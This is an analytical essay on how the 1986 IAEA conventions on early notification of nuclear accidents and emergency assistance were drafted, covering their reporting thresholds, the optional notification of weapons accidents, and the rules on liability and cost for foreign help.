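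The third device was provisional application, which a state could declare when it signed or later. It let a government start sending notifications under the agreed rules while its parliament was still debating whether to ratify them. In August, Van Gorkom asked governments to use the clause, and the Conference's final document repeated the appeal to every signatory that could do so.

Argentina's expert disliked the arrangement. He complained that silence at signature would create obligations, and he called the small number of consents "a worrying indication of the interests which lay behind the convention". He did not say whose interests, but he may have meant those of states with large nuclear industries. These states would usually be the ones sending help, and he had just criticised the assistance treaty for protecting the sender at the expense of the recipient.

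The complaint about numbers has some merit. Three states could bring a treaty into force, and a country that joined later and wanted different terms would need two-thirds of the parties to adopt an amendment. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so Argentina could stay out for as long as it liked.

The complaint about silence was weaker. International law already recognised signature as a way of consenting where a treaty provides for it, and a government could add a few words to its signature to avoid being bound. Some 50 states signed on the first day, and all but three avoided being bound this way. Argentina itself did not sign the notification treaty but acceded in January 1990, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

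### Signatures, ratifications and parties

The Los Angeles Times counted the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries among the first-day signatories. More than 40 delegations that had joined the consensus in the morning did not sign that day. The treaties opened for signature at the United Nations in New York on 6 October. By the time Blix addressed the General Assembly in November, some 60 states had signed, according to the UN record.

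The Early Notification Convention came into force on 27 October through the signatures of Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, of which only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power plants. In its first weeks, the treaty therefore legally required governments to report accidents at very few of the reactors that worried people, and its practical value came mostly from what other governments had promised to do in the meantime.

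Those promises were fairly broad. Britain said it would apply both treaties immediately, before ratifying them. West Germany said it would apply them provisionally, in accordance with its own law, and Austria also promised to comply before they entered into force. The United States made a looser commitment. Herrington said it would voluntarily notify affected states and the IAEA of any accident covered by the notification treaty, without waiting for ratification. On 2 October Blix told members that the agency could do its own part provisionally by adapting its existing internal structure (IAEA, *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions*, 1986).

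The Assistance Convention had the same threshold but took four months longer, entering into force on 26 February 1987. The third consent must therefore have arrived in late January. The delay was probably because the treaty grants foreign helpers immunities and tax exemptions, and many states had to pass legislation before they could accept it.

Even the treaties' sponsors were slow to ratify them. Australia, which claimed a major part in launching the negotiations, ratified the notification treaty on 22 September 1987, almost a year after signing. Austria followed on 18 February 1988. The US Senate had not ratified either treaty when GAO published its report on 8 April 1988, more than eighteen months after Herrington's delegation signed. The delay probably had little effect on American conduct on notification, because Herrington had told the Conference that the treaty would not change his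 country's policy. But it left other states relying on a policy statement that a later administration could have withdrawn.

Membership grew steadily after that. GAO reported in 1991 that more than 70 of the IAEA's 112 member states had adopted the two conventions. The Early Notification Convention now has 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations. Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025. Afghanistan signed on the first day but is still not listed as a party. The Nuclear Energy Agency marks 31 of the parties as having at least one operating nuclear power plant, including the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine.

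## When must a state report? From the guidelines to the notification treaty

The Early Notification Convention requires its parties to report certain nuclear accidents "forthwith". One sentence in Article 1 determines which accidents they must report. The expert group took most of that sentence from the 1985 notification guidelines, but left out the guidelines' paragraph that gave officials a practical way to apply the test. Several governments wanted a plainer trigger for reporting, and Italy was still objecting on the day the General Conference adopted the treaty.

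### What the drafters kept

According to GAO, the Board wanted the notification agreement to incorporate the 1985 guidelines. The experts were selective about it.

| Subject | 1985 guidelines | Early Notification Convention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Paragraph 3.1: an actual or potential release that might cross a border and matter for radiological safety | Article 1: an actual or likely release, with nearly the same test | Kept and made binding |
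| Practical trigger | Paragraph 3.3: an off-site alert under the plant's own emergency plan, if the planning zone crosses a border | None | Dropped |
| Information to send | Paragraph 4.3.2: seven kinds | Article 5: eight kinds, in more detail, plus updates | Extended and made binding |
| Contact points | Paragraph 4.2: available day and night, on tested lines | Article 7: available continuously | Made binding, without the tests |
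| Confidentiality | Paragraph 4.3.4: applies to everything sent | Article 5: applies only to what the sender gives in confidence | Loosened |
| Joint planning | Chapter V | Article 9: states may consider further arrangements | Dropped |

Under paragraph 3.1 of the IAEA guidelines, an event was reportable if a release might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification treaty uses the same phrase and adds "for another State". Neither document defines the phrase. The guidelines were advice to neighbouring countries, which could agree between themselves what it meant for particular plants, but this was no longer practical in a treaty open to every country.

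They also changed the wording from a "potential" release in the guidelines to one that "occurs or is likely to occur" in Article 1. If a reactor's cooling fails and the operators expect to restore it within the hour, a release is possible but not likely. Under the guidelines, the government should probably tell its neighbours, but it could reasonably conclude that the treaty does not require a report.

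In other respects the treaty goes well beyond the guidelines. They dealt with neighbouring states, whereas Article 2 requires a warning to every state that the release may physically affect, and to the IAEA. Chernobyl had shown that an accident could affect distant states. The Dutch delegate told the special session that his country had thought it impossible for an accident at a power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away to affect it, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

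Article 5 draws on the guidelines more than any other part of the treaty does, and most of the items it lists were already in them. The drafters added the location, the assumed cause and a forecast of how the release will behave over time. They also specified what a state should report about the release, though it must provide some of those details only "as far as is practicable and appropriate".

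The location requirement is also qualified, since a state must give the "exact location where appropriate". According to the IAEA summary of the August meeting, Canada's expert put on record his interpretation that "where appropriate" modified only "exact". On that reading, a state could give a site's approximate location but could not omit it.

Article 7 made the guidelines' advice about contact points binding but dropped much of it. The guidelines had recommended several independent means of communication, frequent tests, a procedure for verifying warnings, and an agreed language or code. The treaty requires a contact point that is always available and an up-to-date list of these points, which the IAEA maintains. In September, South Korea's delegate noticed part of this gap and asked the agency to devise a precise reporting format immediately.

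### What the drafters left out

Paragraph 3.3 of the guidelines was meant to make clear when to notify a neighbouring country. It assumed that the operator of a nuclear plant already has an emergency plan that sorts emergencies into categories, some of which require the operator to notify authorities outside the site. It also relied on emergency planning zones, the areas around a plant where authorities prepare protective measures in advance. If the plan required notifying the authorities in the plant's own country, and the zone extended into a neighbouring country, that country's authorities should be notified "forthwith" too.

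Under this arrangement, an operator's declaration of a certain category of emergency triggered the call to other countries, so nobody had to estimate radiation doses abroad first. The guidelines anticipated that such calls would normally go out before anyone needed to take protective measures.

The weakness of paragraph 3.3 was its condition about the zone. Chernobyl lay hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign border, and according to the IAEA record, the authorities eventually evacuated a 30-kilometre radius around the plant. The paragraph would therefore not have required the Soviet Union to notify anyone abroad. This gave the drafters of a worldwide treaty a good reason not to copy it, but they could still have kept the link to a domestic alert and removed the condition about borders. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed something close to that.

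The treaty's other large omission was joint planning. Chapter V of the guidelines recommended that neighbours prepare and update emergency plans together and test them in exercises. It also recommended that they compare their measuring equipment and methods, adopt compatible standards for protective measures, and consider how to let monitoring teams and evacuees cross the border. On joint planning, the treaty has only Article 9, under which states "may consider" further arrangements.

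Iran tried to restore a little of this. Its expert wanted Article 9 to say that such arrangements could include "advance emergency response planning", because he thought a warning would be useful only to a country that had already planned how to respond. When some experts disliked the word "emergency", he offered to delete it. Iran withdrew the proposal in August for the sake of consensus, although its delegate said in September that more than ten countries had supported it and only the United States had opposed it.

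The words seem harmless, since they imposed no duty. The American expert argued that Article 9 already left states free to make whatever arrangements suited them, and that the treaty was "fully adequate in itself". The United States may have wanted to avoid any suggestion that parties were expected to do more. But Iran had the stronger argument about usefulness. In 1986 European governments had struggled with milk, iodine and fresh food even after they knew about the accident, and earlier notification would have helped with only some of those problems.

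Other countries considered the work on planning unfinished. Argentina's expert asked for technical committees to continue work on the guidelines' chapters on reportable events and joint planning. Sweden's expert expected countries to fill the gap with bilateral or regional agreements, which might include "well-defined trigger levels" and joint emergency planning and training. By late September the Swedish government had begun talks on such agreements with several countries in its region.

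### The proposal for a domestic trigger

Early in the August meeting, Italy opened the dispute over which accidents states would have to report. It proposed a duty to report every accident that caused a significant release of radioactive material, whether or not the effects crossed a border. The proposal did not get enough support, and Italy joined Austria and Switzerland in a compromise, which the IAEA report reprints.

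The three-country text would have required a state to report an accident if it led the state to take emergency measures "to protect its population", if it might cause a release across a border, or if it might cause a release that could otherwise matter for radiological safety. The adopted Article 1, by contrast, applies only if there is both an actual or likely release and a possible effect of some seriousness on another state.

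The joint text linked all its conditions with "or", and one of them was that a release "occurs or is likely to occur". Read literally, it would have required a state to report even a tiny release. Its sponsors described a narrower aim. Switzerland's expert spoke of accidents that had led to protective measures for the population, and Italy's delegate later spoke of significant releases that created an emergency outside the plant.

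Under Article 1, officials must predict whether a release could reach another country and whether it could matter there. The proposed trigger would have required them to know only what their own government was doing. Officials who have ordered an evacuation, for example, can't plausibly say that they are still assessing whether it has happened.

Italy's expert objected most strongly to letting the state with the accident judge both the chance of a cross-border release and its significance, at a time when people and organisations might not behave as planned. He wanted to reverse the presumption, so that the duty to notify would hold until it was clear that the accident would not affect other states. He also pointed out that the Board had asked for an agreement on accidents with "possible transboundary effects", without specifying how significant those effects had to be.

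Switzerland's expert argued that notice of domestic protective measures would give other countries that might be "affected by the vagaries of the weather" time to get monitoring equipment and staff ready before any radioactive material arrived. He said the country with the accident would benefit too, because prompt, factual information would counter misleading news reports and help protect its tourism and trade. He overstated his case by describing the threshold in Article 1 as an actual release into the affected state, when the article also covers releases that "may" cross a border.

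Apart from the objection about the Board's mandate, a domestic trigger has two faults. It would produce reports about accidents with purely local effects, and a government determined to keep an accident quiet might delay an evacuation to avoid having to report. Italy was willing to accept the extra reports. The risk of delay is more serious, though a government prepared to leave its own people in danger to keep an accident secret would probably find a way around Article 1 too.

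Italy refused to join the consensus in August and reserved its position. On 25 September it told the special session that the duty to notify was both too vague and too restrictive. The next day, although the wording had not changed, Italy joined the consensus and announced that it would sign, subject to ratification. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987), its delegate repeated that states should report all accidents, including those with effects only inside their own borders.

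### Dutch and Australian readings of Article 1

The Netherlands instead tried to obtain the domestic trigger by interpretation. Its expert, like Italy's, was unsure what counted as significant and how likely another state was to be affected. But his government considered both questions settled if an accident would set off an extensive off-site response under the country's own regulations. It regarded such an accident as important enough to count as one with possible significant effects abroad.

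He would have preferred the treaty to include this. Since it did not, he stated that Article 1 contained an "implicit understanding" to that effect, based on the discussions in August. No other expert contradicted him in the final plenary meeting.

Australia's expert went further and argued that "radiological safety significance" and "transboundary" should be read liberally, with a presumption in favour of notification. He linked this to the duties he believed states already had under customary law.

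These statements have some legal value, because lawyers may consult the record of a treaty's drafting when its wording is unclear, as it is in Article 1. But one delegation's understanding does not bind the others, and silence at the end of a long final session is weak evidence of agreement. If the experts had shared the Dutch understanding, they could have written it into the article, but they had just declined to adopt a text with much the same meaning.

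### The undefined threshold and its defence

Switzerland, Portugal and Canada asked for clarification of "radiological safety significance". After Chernobyl, European countries had interpreted the same internationally adopted radiation limits in very different ways, and Switzerland's expert expected the same to happen with the treaty. He wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define the phrase in "concrete and uniform terms". Portugal's expert hoped that the Board or the special session would find better wording for the thresholds. Austria's expert was willing to wait until after the treaty was adopted for a worldwide definition, but asked for one as soon as possible after that.

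In comments sent to GAO in February 1988, the State Department defended leaving the phrase undefined. It argued that applying a numerical threshold would require officials to estimate the dose that people in another country might receive. That estimate depends on which substances are escaping, how the wind will carry them, and how people will take them in, for example by breathing or by drinking milk. Governments could not realistically agree on all those assumptions in advance, and during an accident officials would have to make "virtually instant calculations when information and data are poor or unavailable".

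The department also thought that a definition could discourage prompt reporting. It did not explain how, but officials given a numerical threshold might wait until they could show that the release had exceeded it, or stay silent because their first estimate fell just below it. Vaguer wording would let a cautious government send a warning on suspicion alone.

Experience from Chernobyl supports the point about data. The Dutch delegate recalled that one of the main problems had been that nobody knew how much radioactivity had escaped, how much was still to come or which substances it contained. Japan's delegate was more optimistic, saying in the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987) that technology could already predict the risk of contamination and transmit the result promptly, and that Japan was setting up a system to do this for its own plants. But such a system needs good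 information from the plant, which a wrecked reactor may not provide.

The 1985 guidelines suggested a middle course, advising neighbouring countries to base their threshold on a range of possible accidents and to compare their methods of calculation beforehand. Two countries could do this for a few plants near their border, but doing it for every reactor and country in the world would have been an enormous job for experts who had only four weeks.

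So the American argument is strong against specifying a number, but it doesn't apply to the Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal, which contained no number and required no calculation. If the phrase is left undefined, officials still have to judge from poor data whether a release could matter abroad, and they have no guidance on how to do so. This works well enough unless a government is looking for a reason not to warn its neighbours.

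The State Department also told GAO that the United States and other member states had agreed during the drafting not to define the phrase. This is true only in that the experts approved a text without a definition, and several of them asked for one the day they approved it.

GAO reported that, even after the treaty took effect, France and Italy worried that a country could again delay notification while it decided for itself whether a release was significant. The European Community was working on a regional agreement with stronger provisions, but it had no plans for a similar agreement with the Eastern bloc, so Soviet reactors like those at Chernobyl would have remained under the treaty's weaker rule.

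### Both wordings applied to Chernobyl

Suppose Article 1 and the three-country text had each been in force on the morning of 26 April 1986, a few hours after the explosion.

The Chernobyl accident clearly met two of the conditions in Article 1, because it happened at a reactor and radioactive material was escaping. The remaining condition was that the material "may" reach another country in amounts that "could" matter there, which does not require certainty, or even likelihood. The core was open and hot gases were carrying debris high into the air, so a competent expert who knew this would have said the condition was met. On the best reading, the duty to notify would have arisen that morning, as soon as the authorities knew the state of the reactor.

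But the Soviet government would have decided for itself whether the test was met. Shcherbina later claimed that officials had not realised contamination would cross the border. Whether or not this was true, the government could have kept quiet all weekend and maintained on that basis that Article 1 did not yet apply.

The three-country text is clearer about when a report was due. Read literally, it required one on Saturday morning, because a release was occurring. Switzerland's expert read it more narrowly, so that the duty to report depended on measures to protect the population. Under that reading, the duty indisputably applied by Sunday 27 April, when the authorities evacuated Pripyat.

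| Wording | Saturday morning, after the explosion | Sunday, after the evacuation of Pripyat |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, paragraph 3.3 | No report | No report |
| Article 1, as the accident state might apply it | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| Article 1, on the Dutch reading | Report, if Soviet rules called for an extensive off-site response | Report |
| Austrian, Italian and Swiss text | Report on the literal wording, perhaps not yet on the narrower one | Report |

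The two texts differ most clearly over Sunday's evacuation. Under the rival text, the evacuation itself would have created a duty to notify. The adopted treaty covers evacuation in Article 5, which lists protective measures among the things a state must describe once it has that duty. A call to Stockholm on Sunday would have come before the alarm at Forsmark, though rain was already falling over parts of Sweden.

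Neither wording could have forced Moscow to report the accident. With the domestic trigger, though, other governments could have shown a breach once they learned of the evacuation and its date, without arguing about what Soviet officials had understood on Saturday.

### Confidential data and other countries' measurements

Argentina's expert was more concerned with what happened to the information than with when a state had to report it. The expert complained, among other things, about Article 5(3), which lets recipients use the information freely "except when such information is provided in confidence".

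According to the IAEA record, he said this paragraph had begun as a good-faith clause, under which recipients were to use the information to protect people's health and not for political ends or commercial advantage. The drafters had turned it into a confidentiality rule, which he feared could obstruct the sharing or legitimate use of data. For instance, a health ministry that learned the composition of a release in confidence might be unable to publish its reason for banning milk.

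The complaint is partly fair, because Article 5 does not limit what a state may label confidential. France's expert went further and claimed that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information if releasing it might endanger national security. Still, Article 5's rule is more open than the 1985 guidelines, which recommended keeping all exchanged information confidential. Argentina's original clause would have had problems too, because a government that restricts food imports after an accident is often protecting both health and its own farmers.

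He also found a gap in the IAEA's duties. Under Article 4, the agency must pass the first warning to any state that the release may affect. It must supply the later, detailed data only on request, and only to parties, IAEA members and relevant international organisations. An affected country that was neither a party nor a member could therefore receive the warning from the agency but not the data. The state with the accident would still owe that country the data, but it is allowed to send them through the IAEA.

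His most important complaint was that the drafters had removed an article that would have required affected states to report their contamination measurements to the IAEA, which could have passed them on to other states. Countries further along the cloud's path could then have followed its spread and taken precautions in time. He said the drafters removed the article because of a legal argument about overlapping information from two sources on the same accident.

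The American expert may have been making the same argument when he welcomed a treaty without "vague or multiple responsibilities", which he thought might cause confusion or controversy in a crisis. He noted that the state that had the accident would know most about it. That is usually true, but in April 1986 the state that knew most said nothing, and the first public evidence came from detectors in Sweden. Under the adopted treaty, a country in Sweden's position may share its readings but has no duty to.

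The omission was odd given Article 8. Under that article, a country without nuclear activities that borders a country with an active nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system for it, if the neighbour has not joined the treaty. Argentina's expert observed that the treaty did not specify what such a country should do with its measurements or who should receive them.

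Sharing would also have required readings that other countries could compare. IAEA officials told GAO that the use of radiological terms during and after the accident had been extremely confusing. The guidelines had recommended consistent measurements and joint trials of equipment, but the drafters dropped the chapter on joint planning, which contained that advice. Van Gorkom, the chairman of the talks, called standard terminology and measurements a high priority for later work.

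On 25 September, Sweden's delegate returned to the subject and asked the IAEA to work with the World Health Organization and the UN's scientific committee on radiation to set up a permanent international system for reporting radiation measurements. The treaty that the General Conference adopted the next day did not require affected states to report their measurements.

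## Must accidents with nuclear weapons be reported?

Under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, states "may notify" others of an accident with a nuclear weapon or a release from a weapons test. Many governments had wanted notification to be mandatory. According to Australia's account in the IAEA record, most delegations and three of the five nuclear-weapon states favoured the broadest possible coverage when the August talks began. The American expert put the number in favour at "many – although not a large majority". The disagreement nearly prevented consensus, since Iran had threatened to block the result and Spain had threatened to stay out of the treaty.

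### What Article 1 covers

The second paragraph of Article 1 lists six kinds of facility and activity. States have no duty to report an accident involving anything else, however far the radioactive material spreads.

| Item in the list | Does it include military uses? |
|---|---|
| Any nuclear reactor "wherever located" | Yes, such as reactors in submarines or reactors that make plutonium for weapons |
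| Any nuclear fuel cycle facility | Yes, such as a plant that enriches uranium for weapons |
| Any radioactive waste management facility | Yes |
| Transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste | Yes |
| Manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and related research | No, because the item is limited to these purposes |
| Radioisotopes used to generate power in space objects | Yes |

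The treaty's list of facilities includes military plants, although the word "military" does not appear in the treaty. The list covers "any" reactor and "any" fuel cycle facility, and Article 1 applies to a state's facilities without exempting its armed forces. The American expert confirmed this reading when he described wide support for covering all such facilities, whatever their location or use. Austria's expert said that the draft included them "expressly", which slightly overstates how explicit the wording is.

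The list omits nuclear weapons and weapons tests, and probably some of the work of making weapons. The list covers a reactor that produces plutonium, but a factory that shapes the plutonium into warhead parts is hard to describe as a fuel cycle facility.

If a nuclear-powered submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank near Indonesia, the country operating it would have to report a release from the reactor that could matter on shore, but not a release from the warheads. This concerned Indonesia, whose delegate told the special session that a country of islands was exposed mainly to releases from the high seas, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

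The Assistance Convention has no such list, so Egypt's expert understood it to be broader. A country could therefore ask for help after a foreign warhead had contaminated its land, even though the warhead's owner had no duty to warn it.

### The case for a full-scope treaty

Supporters of wider coverage wanted a "full-scope" treaty that would require states to report any nuclear accident that could have serious effects abroad, whatever its source. Iran put this most bluntly, in a text that applied to any nuclear incident in any facility or activity, "including nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests". It also wanted the preambles of both treaties to express regret about the world's nuclear arsenals and the radioactive material that tests released.

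Two countries objected. According to the IAEA record, they were the United States and the Soviet Union. Iran's expert did not name them in August, but Iran's delegate did in September.

On 11 August Iran joined Argentina, France, Greece, India, Japan and Spain in proposing a text that did not mention weapons. It would have applied to "any nuclear accident or radiological emergency" on a state's territory or in any activity under its jurisdiction or control. Because the text did not list facilities, it could include weapons without naming them. It also covered releases that could matter in areas outside any state's control, such as the high seas, while the adopted article requires a possible effect on another state.

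Iran's delegate later said that the seven-state text implicitly covered weapons and tests. That is clear enough for weapons but less so for tests. A test that goes as planned is not an accident, so the text would have applied to it only if the fallout amounted to a radiological emergency.

The main argument for full scope was about the people downwind. Austria's expert said people who had to deal with the effects of a release would care little about its source. Malaysia's expert said the treaty only needed to provide for notification and some information to help neighbouring states take precautions.

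The opponents had said that accidents with nuclear weapons were most unlikely because the safety precautions were foolproof. India's expert replied that, if so, there was no reason to leave such accidents out, because the nuclear-weapon states would have "virtually nothing to notify". The opponents had also appealed to national security, but he answered that nobody wished to breach it and that other countries needed only immediate notice of an accident so that they could protect their people.

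### The American objections

The American expert wanted the treaty to focus on reactors and fuel cycle plants, which in his view clearly posed the greatest risk to the public. He did not believe weapons accidents or tests were a large enough hazard to justify the treaty's detailed obligations. He also cited national security, although he did not repeat his reasons at the final meeting. GAO reports that most of the nuclear-weapon states, and some others, did not want to be compelled to disclose sensitive military information about minor accidents with weapons, and this was probably his main reason.

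GAO's "most" seems to conflict with Australia's count of three nuclear-weapon states in favour of broad coverage. According to the IAEA record, China consistently argued for full-scope notification, and France co-sponsored the seven-state text. If Iran was right about which two states objected, the third in favour must have been Britain. But the British expert said that Article 3, which is voluntary, was fully in line with her government's position. If Britain favoured broad but voluntary coverage, GAO and Australia could both be right.

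India's reply is a good answer to the argument about low risk, but not to the argument about secrecy. Even a single report in thirty years might reveal where a government kept a weapon or what the weapon contained. The seven-state text would also have extended the detailed reporting requirements of Article 5 to weapons, so a simple notice would not have been enough.

The concern about minor accidents was weaker, because the duty would have applied only to releases that could matter in another country. The drafters could have met much of the security concern by requiring states to warn of weapons accidents but letting them withhold the details. Van Gorkom, the chairman of the talks, sent the Board five proposals, none of which did this.

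The United States may also have wanted to keep disarmament out of a safety treaty. Iran proposed preambles that criticised nuclear arsenals. Iraq's expert said the difficulties over scope could have been avoided if states had agreed on measures against the arms race at the 1980 and 1985 reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. At the final meeting, Sweden and Finland repeated that a complete ban on nuclear tests was needed. American officials could reasonably have expected that mentioning weapons in the treaty would encourage more such demands.

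The American expert had said several times that, as a matter of national policy, the United States would voluntarily report all accidents that had or might have effects across borders. Taken literally, this included weapons accidents. So the dispute was mostly about whether the United States would keep the right to decide case by case whether to report them.

### How a duty became "may notify"

The Soviet Union later softened its position, according to Iran's delegate, but the United States did not change its own. Supporters of full scope then proposed weaker wording.

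On 13 August Mexico proposed an extra paragraph about accidents outside the list. For these, states would agree not to act "contrary to the objectives and purposes" of the treaty. India's expert said his delegation had also proposed this wording, with support from Argentina, France, Iran, Iraq, Mexico, Spain and Turkey.

The clause mentioned neither weapons nor notification. But the treaty's purpose is to limit harm abroad through early warning, so a government that hid a weapons accident from a threatened neighbour would arguably have broken its promise. The government could also have argued that it had not, because the clause did not say what a state had to do.

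Spain went further towards the American position on 14 August. One part of its proposal covered accidents involving a state's own facilities or activities, and the other covered any other accident that a state reported "as it deems appropriate". Spain's expert said this left the nuclear powers to decide how to report some accidents. Article 3 resembles the second part.

Until 14 August the American expert had instructions to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit", but Washington then allowed him to compromise. On the last day of the meeting, van Gorkom and the chairman of Working Group A consulted the experts who had made proposals and those from the nuclear-weapon states. They returned with a new article, under which states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The American expert accepted the article only after his government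 had examined its exact wording, and he called the result a major concession.

In practice the United States gave up very little. It conceded some recognition in the treaty that other accidents might also call for a warning. Governments can warn their neighbours without a treaty, and the United States had already said that it would.

The treaty's other provisions do not fully cover voluntary warnings under Article 3. The IAEA's duty to pass on notifications in Article 4 and the list of data in Article 5 apply only to accidents notified under Article 2. The IAEA would presumably forward a warning about a damaged warhead, but on a strict reading the treaty does not require it to. The wording also shows signs of haste. Article 2 defines a "nuclear accident" as one specified in Article 1, but Article 3 refers to nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not specify.

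### Assurances that won over the doubters

Van Gorkom asked the nuclear-weapon states to confirm at the special session in September that they would report other accidents voluntarily. Some had already said so in August. The Soviet expert said his country was prepared to inform others about accidents with weapons, and about nuclear explosions, if they might have significant radiological effects on other states. China's expert said his government was prepared to report accidents caused by nuclear weapons. Britain's expert said the same of her government and promised a more formal statement in September.

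France's expert regretted the limit on the treaty's scope but kept his reservation about information that might endanger national security.

These statements mattered to countries that had wanted a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Sweden's expert expected the public to ask why the treaty contained no clear obligation to report releases from weapons, and said his delegation accepted the omission "only with the greatest reluctance". He pointed to the announcements by China, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and hoped that all five nuclear-weapon states would make formal declarations. Spain's expert called the result a "maximum concession" and said he was joining the consensus in view of the nuclear-weapon states' explanations. Indonesia's expert said their assurances had enabled him to support Article 3.

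Some experts described Article 3 as stronger than it was. Iraq's expert said that it ensured notification of all nuclear accidents, and Japan's expert hoped that states would treat it as "a genuine legal obligation". Luxembourg's expert was more accurate. He or she welcomed the treaty's not excluding weapons and tests, but regretted that Article 3 did not require notification.

In his summary, Van Gorkom hoped for voluntary notification "limited only by the constraints imposed by considerations of national security". The United States had refused a duty to notify partly on grounds of national security, and this large exception allowed a government to stay silent for much the same reason.

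### The declarations of September 1986

All five nuclear-weapon states addressed the subject on 24 September, the first day of the special session. According to IAEA records, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States spoke in the morning, and China and France spoke in the afternoon.

| State | What it said it would do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Report all nuclear accidents that created a danger of a release across a border | Said only that it was "prepared" to do so |
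| Britain | Inform the IAEA and states liable to be affected of an accident at its military installations | Did not clearly include weapons away from installations |
| United States | Report any other nuclear accident that had or might have radiological effects across a border | Voluntary |
| China | Report other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across a border | Voluntary |
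| France | Provide "appropriate information" on other accidents likely to have significant effects across a border | Subject to its August statement on national security |

None of the five governments named nuclear weapons or tests in its promise. The Soviet, British and Chinese experts had all mentioned weapons in August, so the more formal declarations were less specific on this point than the experts had been. The published records are summaries, so the speakers may have used different words. Still, a government that wanted to remove all doubt could easily have mentioned weapons explicitly.

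Britain's wording is the most puzzling. Article 1 already covers many accidents at military installations, including those with reactors. A bomb on an aircraft or a lorry might not count as at an installation. Britain probably meant to include weapons, given what its expert had said in August, but its declaration does not establish this.

Weapons tests remained the largest gap, because all five governments spoke of accidents and a planned explosion is not an accident. Only the Soviet expert's August statement had clearly included nuclear explosions.

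According to the IAEA record, Poland's delegate nevertheless welcomed the declarations, taking them to mean that the nuclear-weapon states would apply the treaty to accidents outside Article 1. Argentina's delegate was more cautious, saying that his government would consider whether the declarations satisfactorily remedied the treaty's limited scope.

On 25 September Iran said it would join the consensus if the nuclear-weapon states declared at the Conference that they were ready to report significant releases from weapons and tests. Those states had made their declarations the day before, and none had explicitly promised this. Iran joined anyway on 26 September. Its delegate called the treaty incomplete and said, according to the IAEA record, that his country "expected" the nuclear-weapon states to report such releases.

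The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Conference rejected efforts to make disclosure of weapons accidents compulsory. The Conference's final document "appeals" to states to sign the two treaties but only "takes note" of the nuclear-weapon states' declarations. The IAEA draft of 19 September already contained that wording, five days before those states formally made their declarations.

### Was the compromise a good one?

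According to the IAEA record, Switzerland's expert said in August that the treaties were the first multilateral ones to cover military nuclear facilities and activities. Australia's expert said that legal obligations on both civil and military facilities would be "unique" in a multilateral treaty, and that a text without them would have been indefensible. He praised the two nuclear-weapon states that had at first opposed the broadest coverage, saying they had moved "such a long way" towards this.

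The praise was fair. The coverage of military facilities in Article 1 was a bigger achievement than Article 3 because it required governments that joined the treaty to warn other countries about a dangerous release from a naval reactor or a plutonium plant, even if they wanted to keep the site secret.

India's expert thought the group had been "faint-hearted". He said it was recommending treaties with "congenital defects", which would let some countries get what they wanted while the rest of the world accepted a new discipline. According to the IAEA record, India's delegate repeated the criticism in September and attributed the omission to the defence services of certain countries. He saw no real difference between an accident with a weapon and one at a peaceful plant.

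India's criticism of the new discipline was too harsh, because the treaty placed the same duties on the nuclear-weapon states' reactors and fuel cycle plants as on everyone else's. But India was right about the omission of weapons. Although Article 1 lists the same facilities and activities for every party, leaving out weapons helps only the countries that have them.

The declarations did little to correct this, because voluntary notification still left each government to decide whether to report an accident, and France had openly reserved the right to withhold information. A legal duty is most useful when a government would rather say nothing, as the Soviet government did in April 1986.

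The experts probably could not have secured a duty to report weapons accidents that August. They worked by consensus, and until the day before they finished, the American expert could not accept even an implicit reference to weapons. If the others had insisted, they might have had no agreed text, or a treaty that the United States would not join. For countries worried about another Chernobyl, a treaty that covered the reactors of both superpowers was worth more than one that covered weapons but lacked the United States. India's expert disliked this reasoning, but he recognised it as the principle of not sacrificing the good for the best, and he did not block the text.

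On 26 September, Iran's delegate expressed hope that governments would soon draw up a convention covering all accidents. The Early Notification Convention still leaves a state free to decide whether to report an accident with one of its nuclear weapons.

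## Who pays and who is liable when help is sent

The Assistance Convention caused less trouble at the August meeting than the notification treaty did. Australia's expert called the draft "a settled product", according to the IAEA record. The remaining disagreements were mostly about who should pay for foreign help and who should compensate people the helpers harmed. The drafters won over most governments by letting each state exempt itself from the rules it disliked most.

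### How the texts dealt with the four obstacles

By 1985, American officials had raised four legal problems with GAO: liability, the immunities of foreign personnel, command and expenses. The 1984 assistance guidelines proposed terms for all four. The treaty kept their general approach but changed some important details.

| Problem | 1984 assistance guidelines | Assistance Convention |
|---|---|---|
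| Command | The requesting state has overall control, and the foreign team keeps its own leader | Article 3: nearly the same |
| Cost | The requesting state reimburses reasonable costs, unless the two sides agree otherwise | Article 7: the helper may work for free or ask for its expenses |
| Immunities | "Necessary" privileges for personnel; no duties, taxes or seizure for equipment | Article 8: adds immunity from arrest and lawsuits, and tax exemption for personnel |
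| Liability | The helper is not liable for damage from the accident or from the assistance | Article 10: the requesting state takes over claims for damage done during the assistance, except after wilful misconduct |

Under Article 2, the requesting state specifies the help it wants. If officials don't know what they need, as may happen after a serious accident, they work it out with the assisting party. The technical annex to the IAEA guidelines had suggested sending a small advance party of specialists for this purpose.

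Command of the foreign team was the easiest problem to solve. The requesting state directs the assistance overall, and the helper consults that state and chooses a leader to supervise the team and its equipment. Local officials could presumably decide which building to clear first, but the team's leader would manage the workers inside it.

The drafters dropped the guidelines' presumption that the requesting state would pay for assistance. They also required a helper deciding whether to charge to consider, among other things, where the accident began and the needs of developing countries. But if the helper does charge, the treaty entitles it to "all expenses" connected with the assistance, whereas the guidelines had referred to reasonable costs.

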